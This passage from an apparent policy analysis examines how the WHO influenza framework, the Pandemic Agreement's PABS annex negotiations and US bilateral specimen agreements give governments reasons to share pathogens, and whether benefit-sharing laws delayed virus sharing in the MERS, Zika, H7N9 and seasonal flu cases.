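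Even so, WHO is in a much stronger position than it was in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. It had no contracts then and had to ask governments and manufacturers for donations after the pandemic had begun. They pledged about 200 million doses. WHO delivered about 78 million, to 77 countries, and deliveries began only in early 2010, months after rich countries had started vaccinating. Manufacturers supplied paying customers first, and some governments donated only their surplus. Broken promises explain only part of the shortfall, because demand for the vaccine fell when the pandemic proved milder than many had feared. But Indonesia had predicted the delay, and a claim on each month's output directly addresses it.

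### What a country gains by sharing a day sooner

The framework is a weak inducement for early warning. Under the rule set out earlier, a reward counts only if the country would lose it by staying silent, and most of the framework's benefits don't meet that test. Vaccines go to developing countries according to risk and need, and preparedness money doesn't depend on a record of prompt reporting. According to WHO's *PIP Update July-December 2025* (2026), this money supports pandemic planning in North Korea, one of the most closed states in the world.

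A country that sends its virus a day sooner gets the laboratory analysis a day sooner, which can help its doctors if the virus resists a drug. If the virus becomes the basis of a vaccine, the vaccine may also be ready a day earlier. That could save many lives in a pandemic, but every other country would also get the vaccine a day earlier, including any that held back its own samples. The losses from trade and travel bans fall on the country that reported, and the framework does not reduce them.

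One provision comes closer to rewarding reporting. The 2011 text called for a stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, 50 million of them to help contain the first outbreaks in "affected" countries. A country counts as affected only once a laboratory has confirmed cases there, so a government that hid its cases would have no claim. Vaccine is also most useful for containment in the first days, so a government has some reason to report quickly. But WHO was to build the stockpile from donations, and its anniversary figures list future production, antivirals and test kits but do not mention any H5N1 vaccine in storage.

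The framework's defenders can answer that it was meant to prevent another refusal like Indonesia's, not to speed up the first report of an outbreak. A government that trusts the system has less reason to bargain over each virus. There is also a good argument for distributing vaccine by need. If doses went to whichever country reported first, a country could get them by having the first outbreak, while a poorer neighbour with no cases yet would go without. But distributing vaccine by need gives countries almost no reward for reporting quickly.

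The contribution may do more for early warning by funding laboratories, which help governments find outbreaks they would otherwise miss. This funding also makes a neighbouring country more likely to detect the same virus, which raises q, the chance of discovery. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, acknowledges that the funds are limited and only supplement other money. Divided among 86 countries, the whole contribution would come to about $325,000 each a year, before any deduction for the secretariat or the reserve.

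### Whether sharing rose after 2011

The evidence that countries now share more is thin. WHO's tracking system recorded the movement of 1,492 items of potentially pandemic material between December 2012 and June 2023, but there is no equivalent count from before 2011. The number also depends on how many people caught bird flu in a given year, and it leaves out some samples because laboratories need not treat material sent purely for surveillance or diagnosis as covered by the framework.

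A better measure is the share of countries with human cases of animal flu that sent viruses to the network. WHO reports that this share fell from 80 percent in 2021 to 57 percent in 2022. The 2022 figure represents four of only seven countries, and one more would have raised it to 71 percent. The COVID-19 pandemic had also disrupted flu surveillance. The sample is too small to show that the framework is failing, but three governments with relevant cases sent no viruses that year, more than a decade after the framework was agreed.

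Through a WHO fund that supports shipping, 86 countries made 123 shipments of flu viruses and specimens of all kinds in the first half of 2023, up from 92 shipments by 69 countries a year earlier. WHO attributed the rise to a return to pre-pandemic levels of sharing and to more flu in circulation, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of the Framework, which was agreed in 2011. None of these figures measures the time between a patient's diagnosis and the virus's arrival at a collaborating centre, which matters most for a warning.

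### Sequences, seasonal flu and untested promises

The framework's most serious gap concerns genetic sequences. A company owes WHO products because it receives physical material, and the definition of that material excludes sequence data. Negotiators knew this was contentious and asked the Director-General to consult on it. Since then, manufacturers have become better able to make vaccines from published sequences, as they did with mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. A company that worked only from a sequence could avoid the outside contract. It could get the sequence from shared databases, where the network's own laboratories are supposed to post sequences promptly.

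An expert review in 2016 recommended that WHO look at including sequence data. The Assembly had not decided by May 2018, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Asked To Speed Up Exploration Of Including Flu Virus Information*. In 2019 members made a smaller change, which appears in the second edition of WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses*. Some indirect uses of the material now also require the outside contract, such as when a company has another laboratory work with a virus on its behalf. The change does not cover a company that never uses the material.

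One reply to this objection is that companies still have reasons to use the network, which supplies candidate viruses and the reagents for testing a vaccine's strength. The eight contracts signed in 2025 suggest that the incentive to sign remains. Another reply is that the yearly contribution depends on using the network, so a company can owe money without receiving a virus. Neither fully answers the objection, since the contribution is small compared with a tenth of a company's pandemic vaccine.

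The 2016 review also raised seasonal flu, and members left that undecided too. No contract entitles the poor countries that send seasonal viruses to a share of the resulting vaccines. But new conditions might disrupt a system that has caused little friction and has to update its vaccines on a fixed timetable. Companies already pay something for the seasonal system, since their contribution is based on the running costs of the whole network, which handles more than 12 million samples a year.

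No flu pandemic has tested the companies' promises. The outside contract binds the manufacturer but not the government of the country where its factory is located. In a severe pandemic, that government might ban exports until its own people had been vaccinated. Arbitration could eventually award damages, but WHO would need the doses within weeks. Whether the ban excused the manufacturer would depend largely on the force majeure clause, which covers events beyond a party's control that prevent performance. The standard text leaves that clause for each company to negotiate. Signing more manufacturers reduces the risk if their factories are in different countries, but it would help less if many governments imposed bans at once.

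These limits matter beyond flu because WHO's members want a similar system for other pathogens and were still negotiating it in July 2026 (WHO, 2026).

### The United States' withdrawal from WHO

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It had been one of the network's main contributors, with a collaborating centre at the CDC in Atlanta. A senior CDC official had already told staff in January 2025 to stop working with WHO at once, though CDC scientists still joined the following month's meeting on flu vaccine strains by video.

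When a state withdraws from WHO, its laboratories are not automatically removed from the network. A laboratory's network contract ends if WHO revokes its designation, if the laboratory formally withdraws or if both agree to end it, and the laboratory keeps any obligations it already has. The outside contracts are between WHO and individual companies, so American manufacturers remain bound by theirs. The yearly contributions also come from companies rather than the American government. However, the framework's requests that member states share viruses and support the system no longer apply to the United States, which weakens the expectation that it will send its own H5N1 samples or let vaccine leave the country in a pandemic.

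Other countries can partly bypass the Atlanta centre, because each chooses which collaborating centre receives its viruses. The network has also kept working. WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026) describes an online meeting in August 2026 where more than 150 specialists from the region, including staff of collaborating centres, discussed bird flu. H5N1 had by then reached birds in Australia and New Zealand. A regional meeting is modest evidence, though, and the other centres would need money and staff to take over Atlanta's share of the analysis in a pandemic.

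## Pathogen sharing in the WHO Pandemic Agreement and in bilateral health agreements

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. Article 12 applies the flu framework's exchange of viruses for vaccines to pathogens with pandemic potential in general. Governments have not yet agreed on how the exchange will work, and no state can sign the treaty until they do. Meanwhile, the United States has been offering health aid to individual countries, most of them in Africa, and asking many of them to promise it specimens.

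### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement creates the WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System (PABS) (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences quickly and, "on an equal footing", receive a fair share of the benefits. The flu framework left out sequences, so including them closes a large gap, at least formally.

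In a "pandemic emergency", the treaty requires each participating manufacturer to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the pathogen. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 percent of its production, which is the only firm minimum. It reserves the rest of the share for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for the company's nature and capacity. A company that made 100 million doses a month would donate at least 10 million and would normally aim to keep another 10 million for WHO to buy. The products would go to countries according to public health risk and need.

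These promises take effect late in an outbreak. To count as a pandemic emergency, a public health emergency of international concern must also call for rapid international action, and the disease must be spreading widely between states, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. For an international emergency that does not meet these conditions, Article 12 requires only that the rules include "options" for access to products, so a government that reports the first cluster of cases cannot count on receiving anything.

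The treaty also does little about the losses that deter governments from reporting outbreaks. It gives WHO no authority to make states "ban or accept travellers", so a country in South Africa's position in 2021 would be just as exposed to travel bans.

### Why no state can sign yet

Article 12 leaves most of the working rules, including the definition of a "participating manufacturer", to an annex. Article 31 lets states sign only after the Assembly has adopted that annex. The treaty then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this sequence uncommon in international law.

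There is a good reason to finish the annex first. An annex proposed after the treaty entered into force would bind only the parties that accepted it, so a country could join the treaty but refuse its central bargain. Article 12 also requires every part of the system to start at the same time, so that nobody has to share pathogens before the benefits are in place. Finishing the annex first also delays the treaty's other chapters, on matters such as prevention and supply chains. If a pandemic comes in the meantime, the resolution that WHO (2025) published with the agreement only urges states to act on the agreement voluntarily.

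### The talks so far

The same resolution created a working group to write the annex by May 2026. When the group's fourth round ended in December 2025, the two main camps were still far apart, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Africa bilateral deals steam ahead*. On 1 May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that the negotiators needed more time, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that the Assembly also told them to draft "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO". This instruction makes it harder to rely on voluntary donations.

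The ninth round ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without agreement. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, as reporting considerable progress on both access and benefits. His French colleague, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the talks remarkably constructive. These remarks are weak evidence that a deal is near, since the chairs were also upbeat in May, just after missing their first deadline. Further rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives the May 2027 Assembly as the target. A special session could have adopted the annex in late 2026, but the January round rules that out.

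### Standard contracts

In December 2025 more than 80 states, mainly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts for users of pathogens. The Group for Equity is an alliance of 33 countries that includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the reasons they gave when the September round opened. Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean states, wanted to avoid improvised bargaining during a pandemic. Pakistan's delegate said that goodwill could not replace a legal link between access and benefits. Indonesia, which had made much the same demand over bird flu, saw "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

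The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Buder gives the practical objections of the EU and other industrialised countries. If every user had to accept full obligations from the earliest stage of research, development might slow down, small companies would carry a disproportionate burden, and some users would get their material elsewhere.

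The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest, because the EU's proposal also includes binding contracts and Article 12 already requires them of participating manufacturers. They still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. The EU's worry is reasonable for a university laboratory that may never make a product, but less convincing for a large vaccine maker. WHO has also been slow to sign contracts with flu manufacturers, which is a reason to fix the terms in the annex.

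### Who may see the sequences

In July 2026 each side proposed a design for the whole system. Under the Africa Group's "federated model", described in *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), samples and data would stay with the country that supplied them or with a regional centre. A user would register once and receive a credential, and a central catalogue would pass each request to the centre that holds the data. The analysis would run there, and "only the results leave". A manufacturer would also have to accept the centre's terms and sign a contract with WHO, under which it would donate 10 percent of its products and supply another 10 percent at cost.

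Scientists already share sequences in many places. GenBank, a large public database, lets anyone download them without registering, while GISAID restricts access. The EU's "hybrid model" would build on this by bringing existing databases and laboratories under common rules, with different obligations for different users. It would also let countries share material outside the WHO system on terms they agree themselves, according to *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026).

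Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that the hybrid model would permit anonymous access and let some users escape benefit-sharing. Shashikant reports that the Group for Equity agrees that nobody should get materials or sequences without accepting an obligation in return. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention prefers the hybrid model because it matches how scientists behaved in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. She would add enforceable obligations and permanent identifiers for tracking how people use the data. Both models include such identifiers.

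The African proposal responds to the concern that central control would slow research by noting that a similar European network for human genomic data handles queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. But that is only computing time, and a government that adds its own conditions could take much longer. Central control could also hinder vaccine design, because a company needs the sequence itself and the sequence may not count as a "result" that can leave the centre. Whether sharing conditions delay research in practice is a separate empirical question.

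Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on access to medicines, would drop the link between access and benefits. It expects companies to get many sequences without using PABS, which would leave them little reason to sign. Under its proposal, governments would refuse to let a company register or sell a pandemic product until it had a binding supply agreement with WHO. Pakistan's delegate rejected the premise in November, saying that sequences may be available somewhere but that this is different from lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

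The campaign group's plan closes the sequence loophole better than either model, because a company cannot avoid the regulators of the markets where it wants to sell. It would also take away the supplying countries' main bargaining tool and make them depend on regulators in richer states. However, it would barely weaken the inducement to any single country, since Article 12 already distributes products by need and gives nothing extra to the country that supplied the pathogen.

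### Early outbreaks and a 24-hour deadline

The most important disagreement for early warning is over what a government must do once it has identified a dangerous pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators at the September talks broadly agreed on the steps. The country would assess the risk and notify WHO, and designated laboratories or databases would then make the material and sequences available with identifiers attached. Negotiators have not agreed that any of these steps should be a legal duty.

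Many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen. The IHR's 24-hour limit runs from the assessment of an event, whereas the proposed limit could apply to a virus that a laboratory finds in wild animals before anyone has fallen ill. The EU wants to prevent a country from withholding notification on the ground that there is no active risk. Opponents reply that scientists may find new pathogens in remote places where they threaten nobody, and that a risk assessment should come first. Their concern is reasonable, because a premature notification could cause trade losses over a virus that never infects a person. But an assessment with no time limit would give a reluctant government an easy excuse to wait.

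Developing countries tie the duty to share pathogens to benefits outside full pandemics. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency but will not promise products during one. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that without contracts and benefits at early stages, "we will not be able to take obligations to share". A manufacturer may have little to offer that early, because a new disease often has no vaccine or treatment. Tests can come sooner, though, and Article 12 also mentions training and technical help.

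Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' demands, and relies partly on unnamed delegates. The account still shows why benefits matter to the speed of warnings. Some governments will accept a duty to share only if they expect something in return, even though the system would not reward them for any particular report.

### What companies would owe

Article 12 lists "annual monetary contributions" among the benefits but does not specify which companies would pay or how much. Both models include financial contributions but differ on when a user's obligations begin. If they begin early, they would cover many companies that never sell a product. The Africa Group also wants rules on products derived from sequences, and on the related patents, so that a company cannot avoid its obligations by developing a product a few steps removed from the original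 pathogen.

Industry has been guarded. When negotiators settled the main text in April 2025, David Reddy, head of the drug makers' federation IFPMA, called it "a starting point" (Dawn, 2025). Companies have reason to want clear limits. Pledging a fifth of production costs a company nothing until production starts, but annual payments and legal work begin earlier, and investors may hesitate to fund a product that is partly promised away. A company that finds the terms too burdensome may also decline to participate, and WHO would then get nothing from it.

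### The American specimen agreements

The United States left the treaty talks in January 2025 and in September published its America First Global Health Strategy, which replaces much of its earlier aid with agreements between governments. The funding memoranda run for up to five years. Alongside them, the State Department has asked countries to sign a separate specimen-sharing agreement. *Full Text of America First Global Health Strategy Specimen Sharing Agreement* (Bass) reproduces the model text.

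Under that text, a country must start sending specimens and related data within five days of an American request, unless the two governments agree on a different timetable for that case. The United States may pass the material to up to ten American organisations, such as companies, to develop tests and treatments. The agreement lasts 25 years. Either side can leave on a year's notice, but only once the funding memorandum has ended. If the country fails to share, the United States may change or stop its planned health aid.

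The promises the country gets about medical products are much less certain. If the United States develops a product "primarily" from the country's specimens, it will "prioritize" the country's requests immediately after its domestic needs. It will also make its "best efforts" to offer a price no higher than the one it pays, subject to available funds. Bass, a critic of the agreements, points out that the text never defines "primarily" and that many products draw on samples from several countries. American prices are also often far above what poor countries can afford. The aid is therefore the real inducement. Devex's *The US signs first bilateral health deal with Kenya for $1.6 billion* reports that Kenya's funding agreement, the first to be signed, offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, alongside $850 million from Kenya.

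Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 countries that had signed funding agreements by October 2026. At least eleven, all in Africa, have also signed specimen agreements. *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (Bass, Whiteman and Maybarduk 2026) compares seven of these with the model and finds that they keep most of its wording. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda gained a right to know when the United States passes their samples on, but their versions also drop the limit of ten recipients. These three countries also added terms on using money from their aid agreements to buy the resulting products. Nigeria and Uganda obtained acknowledgement in publications, and Uganda also obtained a promise of access "proportional to country needs".

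### Which governments objected

Kenya says it did not sign a specimen agreement. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya will share data on request if its regulators approve and the data relate to work that the United States supports. A Kenyan health official said Kenya and the United States would test outbreak specimens jointly instead. Tanzania's health minister said that Tanzania had not signed a specimen agreement either.

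Other objections concerned health data more broadly. Munga and Rosero describe a Kenyan court petition arguing that the funding agreement broke privacy law by opening sensitive records to foreigners. Zawya's *Trump's health funding model as Kenya deal frozen* reports the American response that officials would receive only aggregated data without names. Zimbabwe rejected its agreement over data sharing. Zambia questioned the data clauses during its negotiations but signed a funding agreement on 8 October 2026.

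The refusals by Kenya and Tanzania suggest that the United States will fund some countries without a promise of specimens. A government with less bargaining power may not want to test this. All the countries whose specimen agreements Bass and colleagues examined belong to the group demanding control over samples in the Geneva negotiations, where the African proposal states that "custody is never surrendered". These countries have accepted weaker terms from the United States, presumably because the health money is available now and the PABS benefits may never arrive.

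The model agreement lets countries join other sharing systems, provided this does not affect their duties to the United States. Bass and colleagues warn that a company could get samples through the US government and avoid a contract with WHO. They suggest that African governments always share through common databases, so that everyone gets the data at once. However, the model agreement mentions public databases only for sequences, and can be read as allowing this only when the United States asks for it.

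### The two offers as inducements

| | PABS under Article 12 | American model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Countries in need, whether or not they supplied the pathogen | The government that signs |
| In return for what | Joining a common system and sharing pathogens through it | Sending specimens when the United States asks |
| When it arrives | Mainly in a pandemic emergency | Aid over several years, with possible access to products later |
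| Deadline | 24 hours to notify WHO proposed, none agreed | Five days from an American request |
| Reward for speed | None | None, though a failure to share can cost aid |

The strengths of the American offer are that it provides money years before any pandemic, sets a definite deadline, and penalizes countries that miss it. PABS would spread its benefits far more fairly and give every country a reason to support the system, but a government that shared late would receive the same vaccines as one that shared at once.

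Neither offer does much to encourage governments to give the first warning. According to Zawya, the five days in earlier American drafts ran from the detection of a pathogen, but in the text that Bass published they run from the request. The United States must therefore already know or suspect that there is something to request, and a government that hides an outbreak no one else has noticed does not break that agreement.

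Aid on this scale could be a strong inducement if the United States tied it to warnings. The offer to Kenya is worth up to $320 million a year. In the earlier example, where reporting costs a state $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 60 percent, the state needed an inducement of $280 million. If concealment also cost it a year of such aid, the penalty P would rise from $200 million to $520 million and the required inducement would fall to $88 million. This would work only if the aid agreement counted a concealed outbreak as a breach and the government believed that Washington would cut off its health funding during an epidemic.

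## Whether benefit-sharing conditions slow the sharing of samples and data

Vaccine makers and many scientists say that benefit-sharing conditions add permits and negotiations when days matter. Many developing countries and campaign groups reply that countries will stop sharing unless they get a fair return. The American Society of International Law's *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security* sets out both positions. Both could be right, since a condition might delay every shipment by some weeks and still persuade a country to keep sharing when it would otherwise send nothing.

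The question would be easier to settle with records of when a laboratory collected each virus, when someone abroad requested it, when officials gave permission and when it arrived. If paperwork causes the delays, the wait for permission should grow after a country adopts a consent law and stay the same in countries without one. If the problem is unfair terms, refusals should become rarer once governments and users have agreed on terms. The published evidence is much rougher, consisting mainly of a few well-known disputes and lists of delays, most of them compiled by people with a stake in the answer.

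### How a consent requirement holds up a virus

The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty that took effect in 2014, turns the consent principle of the Convention on Biological Diversity into a procedure. Each government decides whether to require consent and whether its rules cover pathogens. In *Navigating the policy landscape*, Geng and Yu (2026) examined the laws of all 193 UN member states and found 93 whose rules cover pathogens. Of these, 75 require some form of permission before access, and 56 require a contract. In *New Report Shows That Politicization of Sharing Pathogens Undermines Global Health Security* (2023), the law firm Covington counts at least 100 access laws and concludes that every researcher needs a new permit each time. That is an exaggeration, because 18 of the 93 countries require no permission in advance and Geng and Yu found no relevant law in another 88.

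Suppose a national laboratory has sent a virus abroad for diagnosis, and a company now wants to make a vaccine from it. Horsington, Abbeloos and colleagues (2023), in *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, describe what happens next. The diagnosis itself usually needs no consent, because most laws regulate only "utilisation", meaning research and development on the virus's genetic or biochemical make-up. Making a vaccine counts as utilisation, so the company must:

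1. ask the country's national focal point, an administrative contact, which rules apply
2. apply to the competent authority, which may be the environment ministry or the health ministry, and sometimes several ministries claim the case
3. explain the intended use in enough detail for the authority to give its prior informed consent
4. negotiate "mutually agreed terms", such as royalties, training or a share of the products

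Even if a virus is already stored in a foreign freezer, a company can't safely use it without permission, since breaking the law can lead to fines or a criminal sentence. An unanswered e-mail requesting permission can therefore stop the work as effectively as a refusal. The negotiators of the Nagoya Protocol foresaw some of this. Article 8(b) requires governments to pay "due regard" to health emergencies and lets them consider the need for quick access. But Horsington and colleagues report that only a few countries have put this into national law, and even fewer have created a fast track.

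Foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock, is a useful comparison because the same viruses are shared under both sets of rules. Between 2018 and 2022, the disease's reference laboratories tested more than 10,000 samples from 64 countries. By contrast, one manufacturer said that no company had completed the consent process for a foot-and-mouth virus in any country that had begun to apply benefit-sharing rules. This suggests that the consent requirement is a serious obstacle for vaccine makers, though companies also keep their virus sources secret and earn little from these vaccines. The evidence also comes from a paper by Horsington and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that make the vaccines. They acknowledge that no major epidemic has yet involved a country blocking access to a strain that existing vaccines could not control.

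### Delays to seasonal flu vaccines

Most of the documented delays concern seasonal flu, which the PIP Framework excludes. National consent laws can therefore apply to viruses that laboratories used to exchange freely. The timetable is tight because manufacturers need about six months to produce the first doses after WHO recommends the strains.

WHO has expressed concern about delays in obtaining candidate strains, according to ASIL, but others have listed delays in more detail. GISAID (2019) described several cases from 2018 and early 2019. National flu centres in Southeast Asia and South America, which had long shared on time, held back viruses because of new national laws and missed the meeting that chooses the vaccine strains. A candidate vaccine virus that fell under French law took three months to reach manufacturers, and in Switzerland the delay was three weeks. GISAID was not a neutral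 source, since it was criticising a WHO report that it considered too favourable to the Protocol and offering its own database as a better model.

Vaccine manufacturers keep a longer count, which they present to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration. Taylor (2022), in *Influenza Vaccine Manufacturing*, reported that national rules had affected more than 30 flu viruses since September 2018. Finding out whether companies could use the viruses took from three weeks to several months, and a growing number of cases were still open. Taylor (2026), in *Influenza Vaccine Manufacturing Industry Perspective*, put the total at more than 40. Taylor works for the vaccine maker Seqirus and owns shares in it, and other large manufacturers reviewed both presentations.

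Neither presentation gives the number of delays that were eventually resolved or the number of viruses that were shared without trouble. The totals do not suggest that delays are becoming more frequent. Manufacturers counted some 30 in the first three and a half years and about 10 more in the next four, although both figures are rounded.

The best-documented case is a flu virus from Cambodia that WHO recommended for the northern winter of 2021–22. It had been on WHO's website for a month before manufacturers could use it, because nobody had established whether Cambodian law allowed commercial use. Companies that started production early risked having to throw batches away. Cambodia eventually approved commercial use but did not confirm in writing that it would not ask for money. In a separate statement, the drug makers' federation IFPMA and two other industry groups said that a manufacturer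 had lost 40 percent of its vaccine production capacity in 2021 because the legal position on one country's strain was unclear. They did not name the company or the country.

That would be a serious loss for one company, but the overall supply shows little sign of it. Taylor reported in a 2022 presentation that candidate viruses and the reagents for testing vaccines arrived on a normal schedule, and that about 174 million doses reached the American market. Laboratories had also prepared reagents for a similar virus from Tasmania. So the harm may have been a narrower choice of strains and perhaps a slightly worse vaccine, which is much harder to measure than a shortage of doses.

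The Swiss case is the best evidence of the cause. Switzerland asked for neither consent nor benefits in 2018, but a three-week delay still arose because nobody was sure whether Swiss law covered seasonal flu or who counted as the virus's "user". Taylor reports that a Swiss virus considered for the 2026 southern-hemisphere vaccine was not delayed, because the approval process was clear. Elsewhere, Taylor attributes many delays to a lack of resources and to out-of-date information about national laws. Confusion and a shortage of officials to answer questions seem to explain more of these delays than bargaining over benefits does.

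### The MERS virus and the Dutch laboratory

The main dispute over Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) was about conditions set by the laboratory that received the virus. The case is nonetheless often cited, along with disputes over Zika and H7N9, as proof that countries' claims over viruses slow science. In June 2012 Ali Zaki, an Egyptian virologist at a hospital in Jeddah, mailed a patient's sample to Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam without the Saudi government's permission. Fouchier's team identified a new coronavirus, later named MERS coronavirus.

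Erasmus then required other laboratories to sign a material transfer agreement. Third World Network got a copy under North Carolina's public records law and describes it in *The Material Transfer Agreement underlying the controversy over patent rights* (2013). Under the agreement, Erasmus kept ownership of the virus and of any invention that included it. Recipients could not pass the virus on without permission, and they could not use it to make products for sale. Hammond (2014), in *MERS Virus Claimed in Dutch University's International Patent Application*, adds that Erasmus delayed sending the virus to other laboratories while it prepared a patent application, which it filed in September 2012.

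At the World Health Assembly in May 2013, Keiji Fukuda of WHO said the agency was "struggling with diagnostics" because of a dispute over who owned the MERS-CoV samples. In CIDRAP News' *Limits on use of samples said to delay MERS-CoV efforts* (2013), Fouchier replies that any public health laboratory able to handle the virus safely could have it, and that diagnostic tests were free to anyone who asked. Canada's national laboratory got the virus, but its director said this took prolonged legal negotiations, and the agreement barred the laboratory from sending the virus to others in Canada.

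It is hard to say how much of this was unusual. According to CIDRAP News' *Saudis to send animal samples to US in MERS-CoV probe* (2013), samples from Britain came with similar limits on commercial use and onward transfer. The lawyer David Fidler, whom Garrett quotes in *Why a Saudi Virus Is Spreading Alarm*, called the Erasmus contract fairly standard and saw nothing in it that should have needed long negotiation. The contract probably slowed some laboratories, and the fear of later patent claims may have put off others. But it was meant to protect a research centre's commercial position, and it would have given Saudi Arabia no share of any profits.

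Saudi officials also caused delays. Until late May 2013 they let only bat samples go to the United States, although investigators also wanted to test camels, sheep and cats. In June, an article reposted by the blog Swine Flu Magazine (2013) said that paperwork was still holding up American scientists. Horsington and colleagues blame Saudi claims of sovereignty for preventing the sharing of samples. That explanation fits the animal samples better than the human virus, which had been in Rotterdam for almost a year. The Nagoya Protocol was not yet in force, so it cannot have caused either delay.

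### Zika samples in Brazil

Brazil comes closer to the delays that critics of benefit-sharing describe. President Dilma Rousseff signed a law on the use of Brazil's genetic resources in May 2015, but the government had not yet written the rules for applying it when Zika spread and doctors began to see more babies with abnormally small heads. Cheng, Satter and Goodman (2016), in *Health officials want more Zika samples, data from Brazil*, quote Paulo Gadelha, head of Brazil's main state institute for tropical diseases, as saying that sending samples abroad was "considered a crime".

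Brazil had probably shared fewer than 20 Zika samples by early February 2016, though a British virologist said that tracking the virus would take at least hundreds. American scientists perfected their tests with a strain from a 2013 outbreak in French Polynesia, and a laboratory in Hamburg got Brazilian samples from wealthy patients who paid for a private diagnosis. Sylvie Briand of WHO thought scientists didn't need the latest strains, because Zika mutated more slowly than flu and had no vaccine to keep up to date. Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, called this "crazy", arguing that scientists also needed current virus for tests and for tracking how dangerous it was.

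The law was clearly a large part of the problem, but not all of it. One WHO official complained that the agency had received no clinical or laboratory findings from Brazil either, and a law on genetic material would not normally stop a ministry from sending those. Personal connections mattered too. Popular Science's *The Alarming Battle Over Who Gets To Study Zika* reports that the few foreign laboratories that got specimens early, such as one at the University of California, Davis, already had Brazilian partners.

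Publicity worked faster than legal reform. Within hours of the report by Cheng and colleagues, Brazil announced that it was sending samples to the United States, according to Associated Press' *After criticism, Brazil transferring Zika samples to US*. The next day, Associated Press' *Brazil considers reforming biosecurity law amid criticism* reported that the cabinet was still deciding whether to change the rules. Zika's arrival in Puerto Rico made talks about access largely unnecessary, because American scientists could collect samples there themselves. Brazil lost whatever bargaining power the law had given it, though there is little sign that it had tried to use any. Its scientists were waiting for regulations, and no one had said what Brazil wanted in return for samples.

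### H7N9 samples from China

China's handling of H7N9, a bird flu virus that began infecting people in 2013, is hard to reconcile with either side's argument. Garrett reports that China posted sequences within four weeks of the first cases in Shanghai and sent the virus to laboratories around the world in under two months. Canada's laboratory director compared this favourably with the wait for MERS samples from Rotterdam. In 2016 China told the World Health Assembly that it had shared 49 virus strains under the PIP Framework the year before, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHA Framework on Pandemic Flu Preparedness Praised, Vaccine Production Still Short* (2016).

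China shared H7N9 samples quickly in 2013, but in August 2018 the *New York Times* reported that it had withheld newer ones from the United States for more than a year despite repeated requests. Some scientists feared that the trade dispute between the two countries would make matters worse. The PIP Framework covered H7N9 throughout, with the same contracts and promised benefits, so a change in terms cannot explain the slowdown. Politics is a more likely reason, although China's export controls or caution about a valuable virus may also have played a part.

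### Why sequences move faster

A laboratory can post a sequence as soon as it has one, while shipping a live virus requires special packaging, a willing courier and often both export and import permits. The law is usually looser for sequences too. Geng and Yu found that of the 93 countries whose rules cover pathogens, only 21 expressly include sequence data, 29 exclude it, 38 do not mention it and five are ambiguous.

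Countries may have been sharing genetic sequences in place of physical flu viruses. According to Intellectual Property Watch (2017), WHO said in early 2017 that countries were sharing fewer physical viruses, while GISAID said that its sequences were increasing. In a survey by ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency, every laboratory that sequenced bird flu viruses said it uploaded the results in real time, although nine reported limits from privacy rules or national regulations.

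Laboratories often shared COVID-19 genomes weeks after collecting the samples, rather than in "real time". Brito and colleagues (2022), in *Global disparities in SARS-CoV-2 genomic surveillance*, compared the dates on which laboratories in 189 countries collected samples with the dates on which they submitted the genomes to GISAID. In the first two years of the pandemic, about 25 percent of genomes from high-income countries were submitted within 21 days of collection, against 5 percent from low- and middle-income countries. Laboratories did not have to negotiate royalties before uploading to GISAID. Much of the gap probably reflects a shortage of sequencing machines, reagents and trained staff, so removing every benefit-sharing condition would not have closed it. Fear of travel bans may also have made some governments hesitate, and the dates alone can't distinguish that hesitation from a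 shortage of capacity.

Benefit-sharing conditions may also slow the sharing of sequences. Knauf, Abel and Hallmaier-Wacker (2019), in *The Nagoya protocol and research on emerging infectious diseases*, write that the treaty seems to have created new barriers to publishing sequences as well as to depositing samples. Their short letter describes their own experience as researchers, so it cannot show how common these barriers are.

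### What caused the delays

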